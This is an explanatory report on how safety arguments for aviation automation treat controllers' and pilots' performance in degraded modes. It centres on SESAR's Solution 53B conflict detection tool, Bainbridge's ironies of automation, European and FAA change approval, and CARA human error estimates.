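# Human Roles and Degraded-Mode Performance in Safety Arguments for Aviation Automation

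## What does a safety argument say about people?

Aviation automation is equipment that takes over, or helps with, work that air traffic controllers and pilots once did entirely themselves, such as predicting where aircraft will be, warning of collisions or holding a course and altitude. Before new automation enters service, its sponsor must argue that the change is acceptably safe. This safety argument is a structured set of claims, each backed by evidence. Some claims concern hardware and software, and others concern people, because controllers, pilots and technicians work with the new equipment and have to cope when it stops. A human performance argument is a claim, which the project must prove, about people's ability to do their tasks.

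### A lost data feed

Controllers in a busy sector, or block of airspace, may use a conflict detection tool that predicts each aircraft's path and flags any pair that would come too close together. To make its predictions more accurate, the tool uses data that the aircraft transmit, including their mass, their speeds and the flight profile in their onboard computers. If this data feed stops, the controllers still have radar and radio, but the tool's predictions are less accurate and they must still keep the traffic apart.

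Something close to this happened in a trial by SESAR, Europe's air traffic research programme. The tool's safety assessment, in SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution 53B SPR-INTEROP/OSED for V3* (2023), includes an exercise, EXE-012, in which a technical fault cut off the aircraft data. The tool was designed to revert automatically to its conventional mode, which works without that data, and the controllers received a warning. They reported that the loss did not affect their working methods.

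Two controllers, a planner and an executive, usually share a sector like this one. The planner checks whether flights due to enter or leave the sector will conflict, agrees the entry and exit conditions with neighbouring sectors, and judges whether the resulting traffic will suit the executive. The executive deals with the nearer future, giving pilots their clearances and changing an aircraft's path when two are converging. If the planner misses a conflict, the executive has to solve it with less time left. On an airliner's flight deck, one pilot flies, by hand or through the autopilot, while the other monitors the flight path and usually handles the radio and the checklists. Technicians on the ground maintain the radars, radios and computers. For the lost feed, they would trace the fault, restore the data and tell the controllers when they can rely on it again.

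Without a tool, a controller finds conflicts by comparing the heights, speeds and routes of one pair of aircraft after another. This is laborious, but it gives the controller a detailed picture of the traffic. SESAR Joint Undertaking expected its new tools to reduce this searching to a minimum and highlight only the relevant aircraft. The controller would then mostly monitor, checking that the tool's selection makes sense. An autopilot changes a pilot's work in much the same way. Although the controller's daily work would change a good deal, the SESAR assessors identified no change in roles or responsibilities, and the executive controller remained responsible for detecting conflicts, with the tools as support.

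### Normal, abnormal and degraded operation

SESAR's assessors use a manual called the Safety Reference Material. They first apply its "success approach", which examines whether operations are safe in normal and abnormal conditions when everything inside the new system works. The "failure approach" covers what happens when something inside the system fails.

In the conflict-tool assessment, normal conditions are those people expect day to day. Abnormal conditions are relatively infrequent circumstances outside the system, such as severe weather or an aircraft emergency, which the operation must work through or recover from. A degraded mode is operation that continues after part of the technical system has failed or lost performance.

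| | Air traffic control | Cockpit |
|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | Controllers handle the usual afternoon traffic with every tool working | The crew descends in clear weather on autopilot |
| Abnormal conditions | Thunderstorms push aircraft off their planned routes | A passenger falls seriously ill and the crew diverts to an unfamiliar airport |
| Degraded mode | The conflict tool loses its aircraft data and reverts to its conventional mode | The speed sensors disagree, the autopilot disconnects and the pilots fly by hand |

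Abnormal conditions can weaken automation without breaking it. When crews ask to fly around a storm, their planned routes no longer describe where they are going, and a tool that relies on those plans will predict badly even though every component is healthy. (SESAR's assessors expected the extra aircraft data to soften this problem.)

Whether a condition counts as abnormal or degraded depends on where the assessor draws the system's boundary. An engine failure is a degraded mode for the pilots and an abnormal condition for the controller who clears a path for them. SESAR's assessors listed the total loss of surveillance as an abnormal condition because surveillance lay outside the tool they were assessing, although a controller in front of a blank screen would surely call it a degraded mode. *Guidance on Degraded Modes Safety for Operational Engineering*, from the European air traffic management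 organisation EUROCONTROL, uses the term more broadly. It treats degraded modes as expected problems for which staff have procedures, and it includes reduced staffing among them. Including staffing is useful because the people on shift are often the fallback, meaning whatever takes over a function when the normal means is lost, and a short-staffed shift has less of it.

These labels affect what a project tests. SESAR Joint Undertaking listed nine abnormal conditions for the conflict tool and reported trials that covered three: an aircraft emergency, the sudden closure of airspace and bad weather. The other six were all equipment failures, including the loss of surveillance, air-ground radio and flight data processing. The trials also did not explicitly address degraded modes of the tool itself; the loss of the feed in EXE-012 was accidental. So most of the evidence about people came from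 situations in which their equipment worked.

### Claim, argument and evidence

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false. Evidence is what somebody has observed, measured or calculated that bears on the claim. The argument is the explanation of why the evidence is a good reason to believe the claim.

For example, one safety criterion for the SESAR tool was that, even with more traffic, there would be no increase in conflicts caused by poor information or by controllers spotting conflicts too late or handling them poorly. Part of the evidence was that the number of imminent losses of separation did not rise in an exercise called EXE-008. That result supports the claim only if the simulated sector resembled a real one, the participants resembled the controllers who will eventually use the tool, and the exercise ran long enough for a harmful effect to appear. A critic could dispute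 any of these assumptions without disputing the measurement.

Assessors therefore also collect backing evidence, which is information about how they obtained the direct evidence, such as who attended the hazard workshop and which method the team followed. The SESAR project could cite its use of licensed controllers, operational experts and real-time simulations, in which controllers work simulated traffic at normal speed. It had no task analysis (a step-by-step breakdown of what each person does), and this is a real gap in an argument that depends on people's actions. The project used material from its human performance team instead.

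A safety argument relies on people. The sponsor has to defend a change to the whole functional system, which is the combination of people, procedures and equipment that delivers an air traffic service. *Good Practices for Safety Assessment in R&D Projects* (Pasquini and Scholte, 2009) already described the system that a provider assesses as including all three. Projects usually break the claim about the whole system into a tree of narrower claims, some of them about human performance.

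Three claims about people are easy to run together:

- People have a defined role. Rules, procedures and job descriptions are enough to prove this. For the SESAR tool, one requirement was that the executive controller "shall determine" whether there are problems between the aircraft's trajectories.
- People can perform the role. This takes observation of competent people doing the work, with realistic traffic and the real interface or a close copy.
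- People will perform the role when the equipment fails. This takes evidence from failures, preferably ones that nobody announced, which catch people in their ordinary state: busy, perhaps tired, and used to the tool being right.

A safety argument goes wrong when it treats evidence that a person has a role as evidence that they will perform it. SESAR Joint Undertaking identified five operational hazards for the conflict tool, including a failure to detect a conflict. For four of the five, the listed protections include the executive controller solving the conflict. This correctly describes the controller's job, but counting it as a protection means predicting what the controller will do late in the sequence, after the tool has let a problem through. The assessment also limits how often the executive controller may misjudge a flight's profile and so allow a conflict to develop, to 3.33 ×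 10⁻⁴ per flight hour, or about once in 3,000 flight hours. That limit is a requirement, so somebody still has to show that controllers meet it.

The direct evidence in this case of what people will do when the equipment fails is the lost feed in EXE-012. It is encouraging but limited, because it relies on the participants' own account of an unplanned event, and the tool reverted to the trial's baseline mode, which was presumably familiar to them. The assessors recommended further investigation of degradation.

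The sponsor has to convince different bodies depending on the product and the place. In the European Union, an air traffic service provider assesses its own changes under Regulation (EU) 2017/373 and notifies its competent authority, usually a national one. If the authority decides to review a change, the change cannot enter service without its approval. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft designs. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft and also runs the air traffic service, and a separate office within the agency oversees the service's safety. A research project's assessment does not replace any of these decisions. SESAR's assessors called theirs a "specimen" because it applies only to the operating environment the project defined.

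### Workload, situation awareness, trust and fatigue

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, distinguishes human performance from human factors, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Its *Manual on Human Performance (HP) for Regulators* (2021) defines human performance as how people perform their tasks, and human factors as applying knowledge about people's abilities and limits to the design of their equipment, surroundings and jobs. Four human factors come up in almost every argument about automation.

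Workload is the demand that tasks place on a person relative to that person's capacity, so traffic that one controller handles easily can overload another. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system, and calibrated trust is reliance that matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. Fatigue is a reduced capacity for mental or physical work, typically after too little sleep, too long awake or work during the body's natural sleep hours.

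Losing the feed could test all four at once. Cruder predictions are likely to produce more false alerts, and sorting these from the real ones adds workload. How quickly the controller notices a conflict the tool has missed depends on how much of the traffic picture the controller already had in mind. A controller who trusts the tool as much after the warning as before will check too little, while one who stops trusting it altogether will check everything and fall behind. Fatigue near the end of a night shift makes all of this harder.

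A project can measure some of these factors in a simulation of a few days, but others develop over months or years. In EXE-008, most feedback for en-route airspace rated it likely that overreliance on automation would degrade human performance in the longer term, while most feedback for the airspace around airports was neutral or rated this unlikely. These ratings are informed opinions about an effect the exercise was too short to observe. The en-route ratings are also in some tension with the same assessment's finding that the tool created no new training needs.

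### Bainbridge's ironies

The worry about overreliance is part of an older, more general argument that Bainbridge (1983) made in *Ironies of Automation*, writing mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She started with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable, wants to remove the operator from the system, and so automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection for which nobody may have planned any support. These tasks are broadly monitoring the automation and taking over when it goes wrong, and automation undermines a person's ability to do either.

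Taking over from automation requires skill, and skill fades without use. Bainbridge pointed to studies in which experienced operators brought a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones made it oscillate around the target. An expert who has spent years watching a machine run the process may have become inexperienced again. Yet operators usually have to take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than average.

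Automation also weakens operators' knowledge, because people retrieve best what they use often and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge added that the first generation to monitor an automated plant are former manual operators, who rely on skills from their earlier work that their successors will never have acquired.

Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the process. An operator in active control has predictions and decisions about its current state in mind, and these take time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get the feel of the process. Someone who must take over from automation immediately has to make decisions with minimal information. A person who has been monitoring automation and has lost the picture needed to take over is usually described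 as "out of the loop."

Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance to argue that even a highly motivated person monitoring a system cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Alarms can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. A person also cannot check a computer's decisions in real time if the designer installed it because it decides faster and takes more factors into account than a person can. The person can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable.

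Bainbridge did consider remedies. A plant that can stop at low cost should shut itself down, but an aircraft in the air has to be stabilised instead. Drilled responses can give operators time if they practise them often on a realistic simulator. Automation should fail obviously, because a control system that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until it is too late to correct. Operators could practise by taking manual control for a short period in each shift, or by using a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. All of these remedies cost money, and Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful systems, which seldom need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. Almost thirty years later, *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*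 (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) used case studies from three domains to identify where the ironies persisted.

This does not mean that aviation should try harder to remove people. Bainbridge expected a substantial human part in automated systems to remain. *The ironies of human factors*, a 2025 reply to her paper, goes further. It criticises the habit of treating variability in human performance as a liability to eliminate or control, and presents it as an asset without which few of the usual safeguards, such as procedures and training, would work. ICAO takes a middle position, in which people cause some risks but are also the reason the system often recovers from storms and mechanical emergencies. On either view, the sponsor of a new tool has to show that people will keep the abilities that the tool's safety argument depends on.

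For the conflict tool, the difficulty is some years away. The controllers in EXE-012 reverted to the conventional way of working, which was also the baseline in that trial. If the tool succeeds, later controllers will have used the richer data on almost every shift, and the conventional mode will be unfamiliar to them even if the procedure for reverting to it hasn't changed.

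## How do projects show that controllers can still do their tasks?

A SESAR project that develops a new tool for controllers has to assess human performance as well as safety. The assessors start from a standard list of human performance arguments, decide which ones the tool affects, gather evidence on those, and report how well it supports each one. The conflict detection tool from the previous section, which SESAR calls Solution 53B, went through this process between 2020 and 2023.

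### The Human Factors Case

The process grew out of the Human Factors Case, which EUROCONTROL launched in 2004 as voluntary guidance for air traffic projects. In *The Human Factors Case*, Shorrock, Woldring and Hughes (2004) argued that a project that already had a safety case (the document that sets out its safety argument) should write a second document, because a safety case can persuade a regulator that risks are under control without establishing whether controllers will trust the new system, find its displays usable or be available in sufficient numbers. They cited several large projects that had run into trouble with display legibility or staffing after their safety cases were approved. They also seem to have been unsure how far safety cases dealt with people's recovery from system failures, since they put a question mark against that entry in their table of typical issues.

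Recovery from failures was one of six issues that every Human Factors Case had to cover. The others were human-machine interaction, organisation and staffing, training, procedures and roles, and teamwork. Shorrock and his co-authors wanted projects to ask, among other things, whether controllers could still take over if the system failed or started generating bad data.

A Human Factors Case had four stages. First, the project team identified the human factors issues. Second, it did the studies needed to resolve them and recorded the conclusions. Third, it described how it would monitor the issues once the system was in service. Finally, an independent assessor reviewed the case. By 2011, EUROCONTROL's *Support Material for Human Factors Case application* described a five-stage process.

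SESAR needed a method that many organisations could share. Its partners included aircraft manufacturers, equipment suppliers and air traffic service providers from across Europe. Some had a human factors department, while others had no human factors specialists. Between 2010 and 2014 they developed a new process from the Human Factors Case and similar methods (Biede and Pelchen-Medwed, 2017, *Effectiveness of the application of the Human Performance Assessment Process in SESAR*). The main change was to organise the work around claims and evidence. The reason, according to SESAR's *Final Project Report*, was that the programme can compare and combine projects' findings if every project has to support the same claims.

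SESAR's process has no stage for monitoring a system in service, which is understandable in a research programme, and no separate stage for independent assessment. The partnership that runs the current programme, SESAR 3, does review projects' documents for quality and maturity, but in 2017 Biede and Pelchen-Medwed found no system for ensuring that reviewers judged the human performance content by similar criteria.

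The detailed instructions are in the Human Performance Guidance, a manual that SESAR keeps in its programme library and has revised several times. EGHD (2022), an expert group on the human side of European air traffic reform, cited a 2018 edition. SESAR 3 still uses the process, and under SESAR 3 JU's *SESAR 3 Joint Undertaking Project Handbook* (2022), projects must follow the guidance and attach the assessment to the solution's requirements document. EUROCONTROL (2026) gave human performance its own agenda item, straight after safety, at a February 2026 workshop on fitting remotely piloted aircraft into controlled airspace.

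### The argument tree

The human performance arguments form a tree with four main branches. Each branch divides into narrower and narrower arguments until the claims are specific enough to test. For example, the roles branch begins with the claim that the human's role is consistent with human capabilities and limitations. Argument 1.3, under this claim, is that people can achieve their tasks in normal and abnormal conditions and in degraded modes.

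| Branch | What its arguments cover | What the assessors examined for the conflict tool |
|---|---|---|
| Human roles | Roles and responsibilities; operating methods; tasks | Operating methods; tasks |
| Human and system | Division of tasks between person and machine; technical performance; user interface | All of these |
| Teams and communication | Team composition; division of tasks within the team; communication | Communication |
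| Transition factors | Acceptance and job satisfaction; competence; staffing; recruitment; training | Acceptance and job satisfaction; staffing |

The assessors concluded that eight of twelve arguments at this level applied to the conflict tool. (Their own table of changes has fourteen headings at this level, and they did not explain the difference.)

An assessment has four steps:

1. The assessors make sure they understand the concept. They read the project's documents, talk to the developers, compare today's way of working with the proposed one and write down their assumptions. They also establish how mature the concept is.
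2. They use the tree to work out the implications for people. For each relevant argument they describe the issues that could harm performance and the benefits the project expects, and then plan activities to gather evidence, such as task analyses, workshops or simulations.
3. They carry out the activities and use the results to improve the concept as well as to test it.
4. They collate the findings, turn them into recommendations and requirements, and conclude whether the concept is ready for the next phase of development.

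SESAR Joint Undertaking reported that the conflict tool team held two planning workshops, in December 2020 and February 2021, ran four real-time simulations in 2022, and held a workshop in February 2023 to consolidate the results. The team logged issues, evidence and recommendations in a spreadsheet throughout.

The second step matters because assessors gather no evidence specifically for an argument they rule out there. They ruled out training, for instance, because they had identified no change in training needs. Yet the only formal requirement in the finished assessment is to develop classroom and on-the-job training in the new functions. Controllers had said in debriefings that they would need this training before they started using the tools. The mistake came to light in the simulations only because controllers raised a subject that the assessors had not planned to examine.

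### Argument 1.3 in the simulations

The claim that people can achieve their tasks is too broad to test directly, so the tree divides it into claims about error, timeliness, workload, trust and situation awareness. The workload claim is that workload is acceptable. The assessors expected the tool's more accurate information to reduce workload, and planned to check this with questionnaires and recorded simulation data. A success criterion specifies the result that would support the claim, which might be that controllers rate their workload no higher with the tool than without it. The assessors kept the actual criteria in their log and reported most of the results in words such as "acceptable" and "reduced."

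The best described of the four simulations is EXE-008, which used nine licensed, active controllers and a model of the airspace around and above Sofia. The team took traffic recorded on the busiest day of 2019 and added 10%. Controllers handled this traffic without the tool, and then with the tool in three versions, in which 0%, 30% and 50% of aircraft supplied the flight profiles from their onboard computers. Every version included emergencies or other abnormal situations.

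The assessors reached these results on the five parts of Argument 1.3:

| Claim | Evidence the assessors planned to collect | What they reported | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The potential for human error is as low as possible | Errors and recoveries, with and without the tool | Controllers found the methods clear and the tool acceptable, but the display was occasionally overwhelming | Closed |
| Controllers can do their tasks in time | Observations, recordings and interviews | Controllers said they could, and they lost less time on spurious conflicts | Closed |
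| Workload is acceptable | Questionnaires and recordings | Workload was lower with the tool in EXE-008 and EXE-012 | Closed |
| Trust is appropriate | Questionnaires and data on how controllers used the tool | Average ratings were medium to high | Open |
| Controllers keep enough situation awareness | Questionnaires, and questions that probe what controllers know about the traffic | It improved in EXE-008 and was acceptable in EXE-012 | Closed |

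The assessors closed an issue if they had answered it sufficiently or if they foresaw no need for further work on it, so the label "closed" reflects planning decisions as well as judgements about evidence. For example, they closed the claim that workload was acceptable because workload fell in EXE-008 and EXE-012. In the human and system branch, they recorded the same finding against a very similar claim, about the workload that comes from dividing tasks between person and machine, but left that claim open.

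The evidence on error is thin. The plan was to compare errors and recoveries with and without the tool and have safety specialists analyse the consequences. The assessors recorded no count of errors. They mostly reported that controllers found the methods clear and the tool suitable, with some reservations about its compatibility and about the display when a conflict involved several aircraft. People can like a tool and still make mistakes with it, often without noticing, so acceptance is a poor substitute for the comparison.

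The assessors described the feedback from EXE-008 as "a solid base for statistical significance." That description is too generous, because the feedback came from only nine controllers, who worked with one provider's airspace over a short trial. Extra ratings from the same people don't enlarge that sample. A group that size can reveal a large and consistent improvement in workload, but very little about errors that a controller makes once in thousands of hours, or about the controller who copes least well.

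The claim about trust was rightly left open. It states that controllers' trust in the tool is appropriate, meaning that it matches the tool's reliability, but the only issue the assessors listed under it was that controllers might trust the tool too little. Medium to high trust ratings partly address that issue, but controllers who trust the tool too much would be expected to give similar ratings. To distinguish appropriate trust from excessive trust, a trial has to make the tool wrong some of the time and record whether controllers notice.

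The controllers' specific complaints were more informative than their ratings. One new function, Descent When Ready, supported a clearance that lets an aircraft begin its descent at the point its onboard computer has planned. Controllers disliked giving this clearance when there was traffic below, even though they knew the planned profile would keep the aircraft apart. They also worried that pilots would take "when ready" to mean they could descend at any time. The assessors recommended investigating the wording and adding a monitor to warn the controller if the descent no longer met the conditions the prediction had assumed. They also recommended showing controllers how accurate each conflict prediction was likely to be, since some aircraft supply better data than others. This would help controllers calibrate their trust, and it shows how the third step can improve a design.

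The result for situation awareness was less clear than the table suggests. In EXE-011, which used Polish airspace, controllers reported that their situation awareness had fallen. The assessors recorded this under shared situation awareness in the teams branch, and left that claim open. They closed the claim about individual situation awareness without mentioning the drop. They suggested that the unfamiliar system and an unstable simulation platform could partly explain it. This is plausible, since the controllers complained about the platform, the amount of training and the volume of traffic. But controllers will also be unfamiliar with the tool when it first enters service.

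### Failures and manual control

Argument 1.3 explicitly includes degraded modes, but none of its five parts is specifically about them. The detailed claims about failures are elsewhere in the tree. One is that operating methods cover degraded modes. Another is that people can switch between automatic and manual modes promptly and accurately, whether by choice or because of a failure.

The assessors had planned to work with safety and operational specialists to identify the degraded situations and check that procedures covered them. They did not simulate any, so they could report only the accidental loss of aircraft data in EXE-012, and they kept the issue open. They noted in their final checklist that the trial had provided results only for a complete loss of the data, not for corrupted data.

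Corrupted data could be much harder to deal with. After the complete loss, a warning showed the controllers what had happened. If an aircraft transmitted a wrong but believable mass, the tool might keep displaying a precise but mistaken prediction without any warning, and the controller would first have to notice the failure. This is why Bainbridge wanted automation to fail obviously. The second half of the question that Shorrock and colleagues put to projects in 2004 is also about this kind of failure, in which a system "starts to generate bad data."

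A related claim is that controllers can follow the operating methods accurately and on time in normal, abnormal and degraded operation. The assessors closed this claim using evidence from normal and abnormal scenarios, but in the same entry they called for further investigation of degraded scenarios.

Argument 2.1.3 concerns switching between automatic and manual modes. The plan was to measure in simulations how promptly and accurately controllers switched, and to have safety specialists examine the consequences. The assessors reported that the scenarios did not directly address switching. Instead, they offered an observation from EXE-008 that the controllers had not relied solely on the tool and had kept scanning for conflicts and considering their own solutions, as they would at work.

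The observation from EXE-008 is reassuring about those nine controllers in that week. They had spent their careers finding conflicts themselves, and the trial was too short for them to lose the habit. But the tool is meant to relieve controllers of most of this searching, a benefit that the assessors marked closed. Controllers who keep scanning constantly don't get much of that benefit, and once they stop, the observation is no longer evidence of how they would manage without the tool. The project needed a trial in which controllers had come to depend on the tool and then lost it, which a few days of simulation could not easily provide.

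The assessors closed 13 of the 23 issues and benefits in the assessment. The ten left open included all six issues about the division of tasks between person and machine.

### The maturity verdict

SESAR judged this kind of work on a scale from V1, where the question is whether a concept is feasible, to V3, the last stage before industrial development. At the end of V3, the assessors completed a checklist of fourteen questions about human performance. They answered "yes" to thirteen and "no" to the other, which was also favourable because the question was whether the tool might require changes to regulation. They found no human performance problem that should block the solution.

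One question was whether users had tested the solution in sufficiently realistic conditions, "including abnormal and degraded conditions." The assessors answered yes, but commented that EXE-012 only partially addressed degraded modes and that EXE-011 had too few runs, an unstable platform and insufficient training. They were open about these limits, and may have thought yes was reasonable because most of the question had a good answer. But a manager who reads only the answers will get the wrong idea of what the project tested.

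Another checklist question was whether the project had prepared the next phase sufficiently, including the open issues. The answer was again yes, and both next steps listed there concern Descent When Ready. None of the eight recommendations in the assessment's register mentions degraded modes or switching to manual control. The call for further investigation of degraded scenarios appears only in the detailed results table.

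Independent reviewers might have objected to this, but the report's space for external reviewers is blank. The three named reviewers are from the Bulgarian and Swiss air traffic service providers and Airbus, all partners in the project.

### The 2017 review

Solution 53B is one project and may not be typical. Biede and Pelchen-Medwed carried out the widest review of the process, using the records of SESAR's first development phase, from 2009 to 2016. They divided the programme into 32 "operational focus areas," or groups of related improvements, such as remote towers and airport safety nets. Of these, 21 needed a human performance assessment, and 13 applied the process.

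Eight projects did not apply the process, mostly for practical reasons. Some couldn't find suitable staff, some heard about the guidance too late, and some had trouble fitting an outside specialist into a team already at work. In others, operational or validation specialists did the human factors work. Projects that did apply the process often used it only for a single exercise or one part of a concept. The authors estimated that a project had six partner organisations on average, and found about two human factors specialists in each.

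The process assumes that a project will have closed most of its issues by the end of V3. The nine projects at that stage with data had closed an average of 30% of their issues, with a range from none to 64%. For recommendations, the average was 24% across four projects.

These percentages are hard to interpret. One assessment listed four issues and another listed 278, and a team that divides a problem into many small issues will get a different closure rate from one that records it as a single issue. Some companies may also have kept issues out of the record to protect their industrial property. Solution 53B closed 57% of its issues, compared with an average of 30%, but those it left open include the ones that matter most if the tool fails. Biede and Pelchen-Medwed themselves doubted that counting issues would remain a good measure of the process.

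The review shows that projects regularly reached the end of V3 with most of their human performance questions unanswered. The authors wondered whether the concepts were as mature as the projects had declared, and warned that teams might apply the process merely to show compliance. These criticisms are notable because both authors worked for organisations that had helped to develop the process, Airbus and EUROCONTROL, and concluded overall that projects had applied it effectively "to the extent possible." They could not check whether assessed tools worked better in service, because few solutions had been deployed.

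### Leaving the rest to local assessment

A favourable verdict at the end of research means that the concept is ready for industrial development, not that it has been approved. SESAR passes on documents that include the requirements, with the human performance assessment attached, and a note recommending further work for later phases. A manufacturer then builds a product, and an air traffic service provider that wants to install it has to make its own safety argument. The provider can use SESAR's results as evidence to the extent that its traffic, equipment and controllers resemble those in the simulations.

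Biede and Pelchen-Medwed relied on this later work when they argued that it may be acceptable to go ahead with many issues unresolved, provided that a further assessment confirms that the concept is feasible where controllers will use it. That assessment should also resolve the relevant issues and implement the relevant recommendations. They warned that a provider that skips it may introduce a system that its users don't entirely accept, or leave unknown risks uncontrolled.

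For some issues this is the right division of labour. A research project cannot settle one provider's rosters, write its local procedures or train its staff. A provider can also test failures of the actual product, connected to its own radar and flight data systems, with the controllers who will have to deal with them. This was impossible in the Solution 53B trials.

It is less convincing for the division of tasks between person and machine. By the time a provider buys a tool, the manufacturer has already decided what it does, what it shows and what it leaves to the controller. If a local trial finds that controllers can't take over in time, the provider can add training or reduce traffic, but redesigning the tool will be slow and expensive. Shorrock and colleagues urged projects to do human factors studies early for this reason, and complained that simulations usually came too late to improve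 a system cost-effectively. They also warned that controllers can often handle far more traffic in simulations than in real life, partly because they have fewer distractions. A local simulation has the same weakness.

Local assessors may also lack specialists. Several research projects skipped the process because they lacked suitable people, and there is little reason to expect a small provider to have more of them. EGHD collected its members' experiences of successful and less successful changes, along with research on the barriers to human factors work, so a good local assessment evidently cannot be taken for granted. Biede and Pelchen-Medwed also had no evidence that local assessments close the issues that research leaves open. They acknowledged that nobody had yet systematically applied the process to the transition from research into operation.

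Local assessors also need to know which issues are still open. Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues describe a similar problem with AI-based systems in *HUCAN*, a SESAR 3 project on certifying advanced automation. They say that without a structured plan for development and compliance, no formal mechanism ensures that later stages consider requirements such as safe degradation. A provider that installed the Solution 53B tool would need to test it with corrupted data and test what happens when controllers who are used to it have to work without it. The recommendations register includes neither test, so the provider's assessors would have to find the open issues in the full table of results and work out which tests were missing.

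## How much can a risk calculation rely on human action?

When a provider makes its own safety argument for a new conflict tool, its assessors have to judge how often controllers will fail to take the actions the argument depends on. They can describe this in words, or estimate a probability and put it into the same calculation as the equipment's failure rate. A probability is easier to combine and compare, but a guess expressed that way can be mistaken for a measurement.

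### Approving a change in Europe

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/373* (2017) requires the provider's assessment to cover the equipment, procedures and people that are changing, their interactions with everything that stays the same, the transition into service and the planned degraded modes. So the provider has to include the loss of a data feed even if it rarely happens.

The work goes roughly as follows:

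1. The assessors identify hazards, such as a conflict that neither the tool nor the controllers detect.
2. They set safety criteria, which are the standards that the change has to meet. A criterion can be a numerical level of risk or another measure that relates to risk, such as the number of imminent losses of separation. Normally, a service that meets the criteria should be at least as safe as it was before the change.
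3. They analyse the risks and compare them with the criteria.
4. If the risks are too high, they add mitigations, such as a warning, a new procedure or a limit on traffic, and verify that the change now meets the criteria.
5. They specify what the provider will monitor in service to check that it still meets them.

The provider also has to give assurance that the criteria are the right ones and that the service will meet them and keep meeting them. This assurance must be a complete, documented argument with enough evidence to justify confidence.

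The amount of safety management work depends on the provider's size and complexity. Under EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Guidance Material (GM) to Part-ATS* (2017), a small, non-complex provider may manage risk with hazard checklists, while a complex one should have a safety manager who is independent of line management.

Besides notifying its authority, the provider must inform other service providers affected by the change and, where feasible, affected aviation businesses such as airlines, according to workshop material from EUROCONTROL and CANSO, the trade association of air traffic service providers (2019). Even if the authority reviews the change, it will not check everything. The UK CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, tells its assessors that making every possible check is impractical and that they should first determine which risks will govern the review. A weak claim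 about controllers may therefore go unexamined if nobody recognises how much depends on it.

### The FAA's process

The part of the FAA that runs the US air traffic service follows the agency's *Safety Management System Manual* (2026). A team describes the system, identifies hazards, analyses and assesses the risk of each one, and treats the risks that need reducing. The team also predicts the residual risk (the risk that will remain after treatment) and sets measurable targets for checking that prediction in service. Teams drawn from several parts of the agency normally rate risks using the common severity and likelihood matrices in a separate FAA order, while an organisation working alone can keep its own method.

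These steps are much like Europe's. The main difference is that an FAA team predicts a residual risk for each hazard, which monitoring can later show to be wrong, while a European provider chooses its criteria and argues that the change meets them. That argument may miss a problem with people unless the provider chooses criteria that would reveal it. The provider also has to devise a severity scale for its risk analysis, because the regulation doesn't prescribe one.

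The FAA says that no organisation can eliminate human error, however good its training. It says designers should remove as many opportunities for error as they can, then make the remaining errors obvious, stop them from spreading and give people a way to recover. The agency adds that when investigators look into an event blamed on human error, they often find a flawed display, poor training, a bad manual or too much work. An error probability in a risk calculation therefore describes a person in a particular situation, and it will change if the situation changes.

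### When the tool works and when it fails

EASA has proposed adding guidance to the European rules on the scope of a change, the risk analysis and the choice of safety criteria. The guidance is based on SESAR's Safety Reference Material.

That manual's success and failure approaches lead to two separate sums in a risk calculation, and it is easy to do only the one for failures. Suppose a conflict tool fails once in 10,000 sector-hours, where a sector-hour is one sector open for one hour. The tool works nearly all the time, so even a small harmful effect on controllers while it is working, perhaps from a cluttered display, can cause trouble over far more hours than a failure can. If the working tool led to one extra missed conflict per million sector-hours, it would add more risk than all the failures in the worked example below.

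Each calculation also needs a different probability of controller error. While the tool works, the controller is checking good information. When it fails, the controller becomes the fallback and has to find conflicts with little warning and perhaps little recent practice. A project may reasonably argue that the benefits of a working tool outweigh the risk from its failures, but it needs evidence for both the benefits and the risk. If Bainbridge was right that unused skills fade, a tool that works very well for years will gradually make controllers more likely to err when it fails.

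### HEART and CARA

A human error probability is the estimated chance that a person fails at a given task on one occasion. The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which J.C. Williams published in 1986, is a quick way to estimate it. The analyst chooses the generic task that best matches the real one, then multiplies that generic task's error probability by a factor for each condition that makes error more likely.

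EUROCONTROL supported a version for air traffic control called Controller Action Reliability Assessment (CARA). Gibson and Kirwan, in *Application of the CARA HRA Tool to Air Traffic Management Safety Cases*, kept HEART's formula but replaced its generic tasks with ones that controllers would recognise:

Error probability = N × [(M₁ − 1) × A₁ + 1] × [(M₂ − 1) × A₂ + 1] × …

N is the nominal probability for the generic task. Each M is the maximum factor by which a condition can multiply N, for example 11 for time pressure and 20 for unfamiliarity or inadequate training. Each A is the analyst's judgement of how strongly the condition applies, from 0.05 for a very weak effect to 1 for the full effect. If time pressure applies at a strength of 0.4, its factor is (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1, or 5.

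These are some of the nominal values in CARA:

| Generic task | Nominal error probability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to a unique, trusted alarm with sound and a visual signal | 0.0004 | None given |
| Handle a routine element of traffic | 0.003 | None (holding value) |
| Solve a conflict of some complexity | 0.01 | None (holding value) |
| Respond to a visual change on the display | 0.13 | 0.05 to 0.3 |
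| Solve a complex conflict under time pressure | 0.19 | 0.09 to 0.39 |
| Notice an unanticipated change on the radar display | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.5 |

The difference between the top and bottom rows matters for the Solution 53B tool. If the warning that followed the complete loss of aircraft data was as distinctive as the alarm in the top row, CARA would predict that a controller misses it about once in 2,500 occasions. Corrupted data would come with no warning. The closest match is the bottom row, which includes a corrupted label on the radar display and has the controller failing about three times in ten. The match is imperfect because a wrong prediction from the tool may not change the display at all, which would presumably make it harder to notice.

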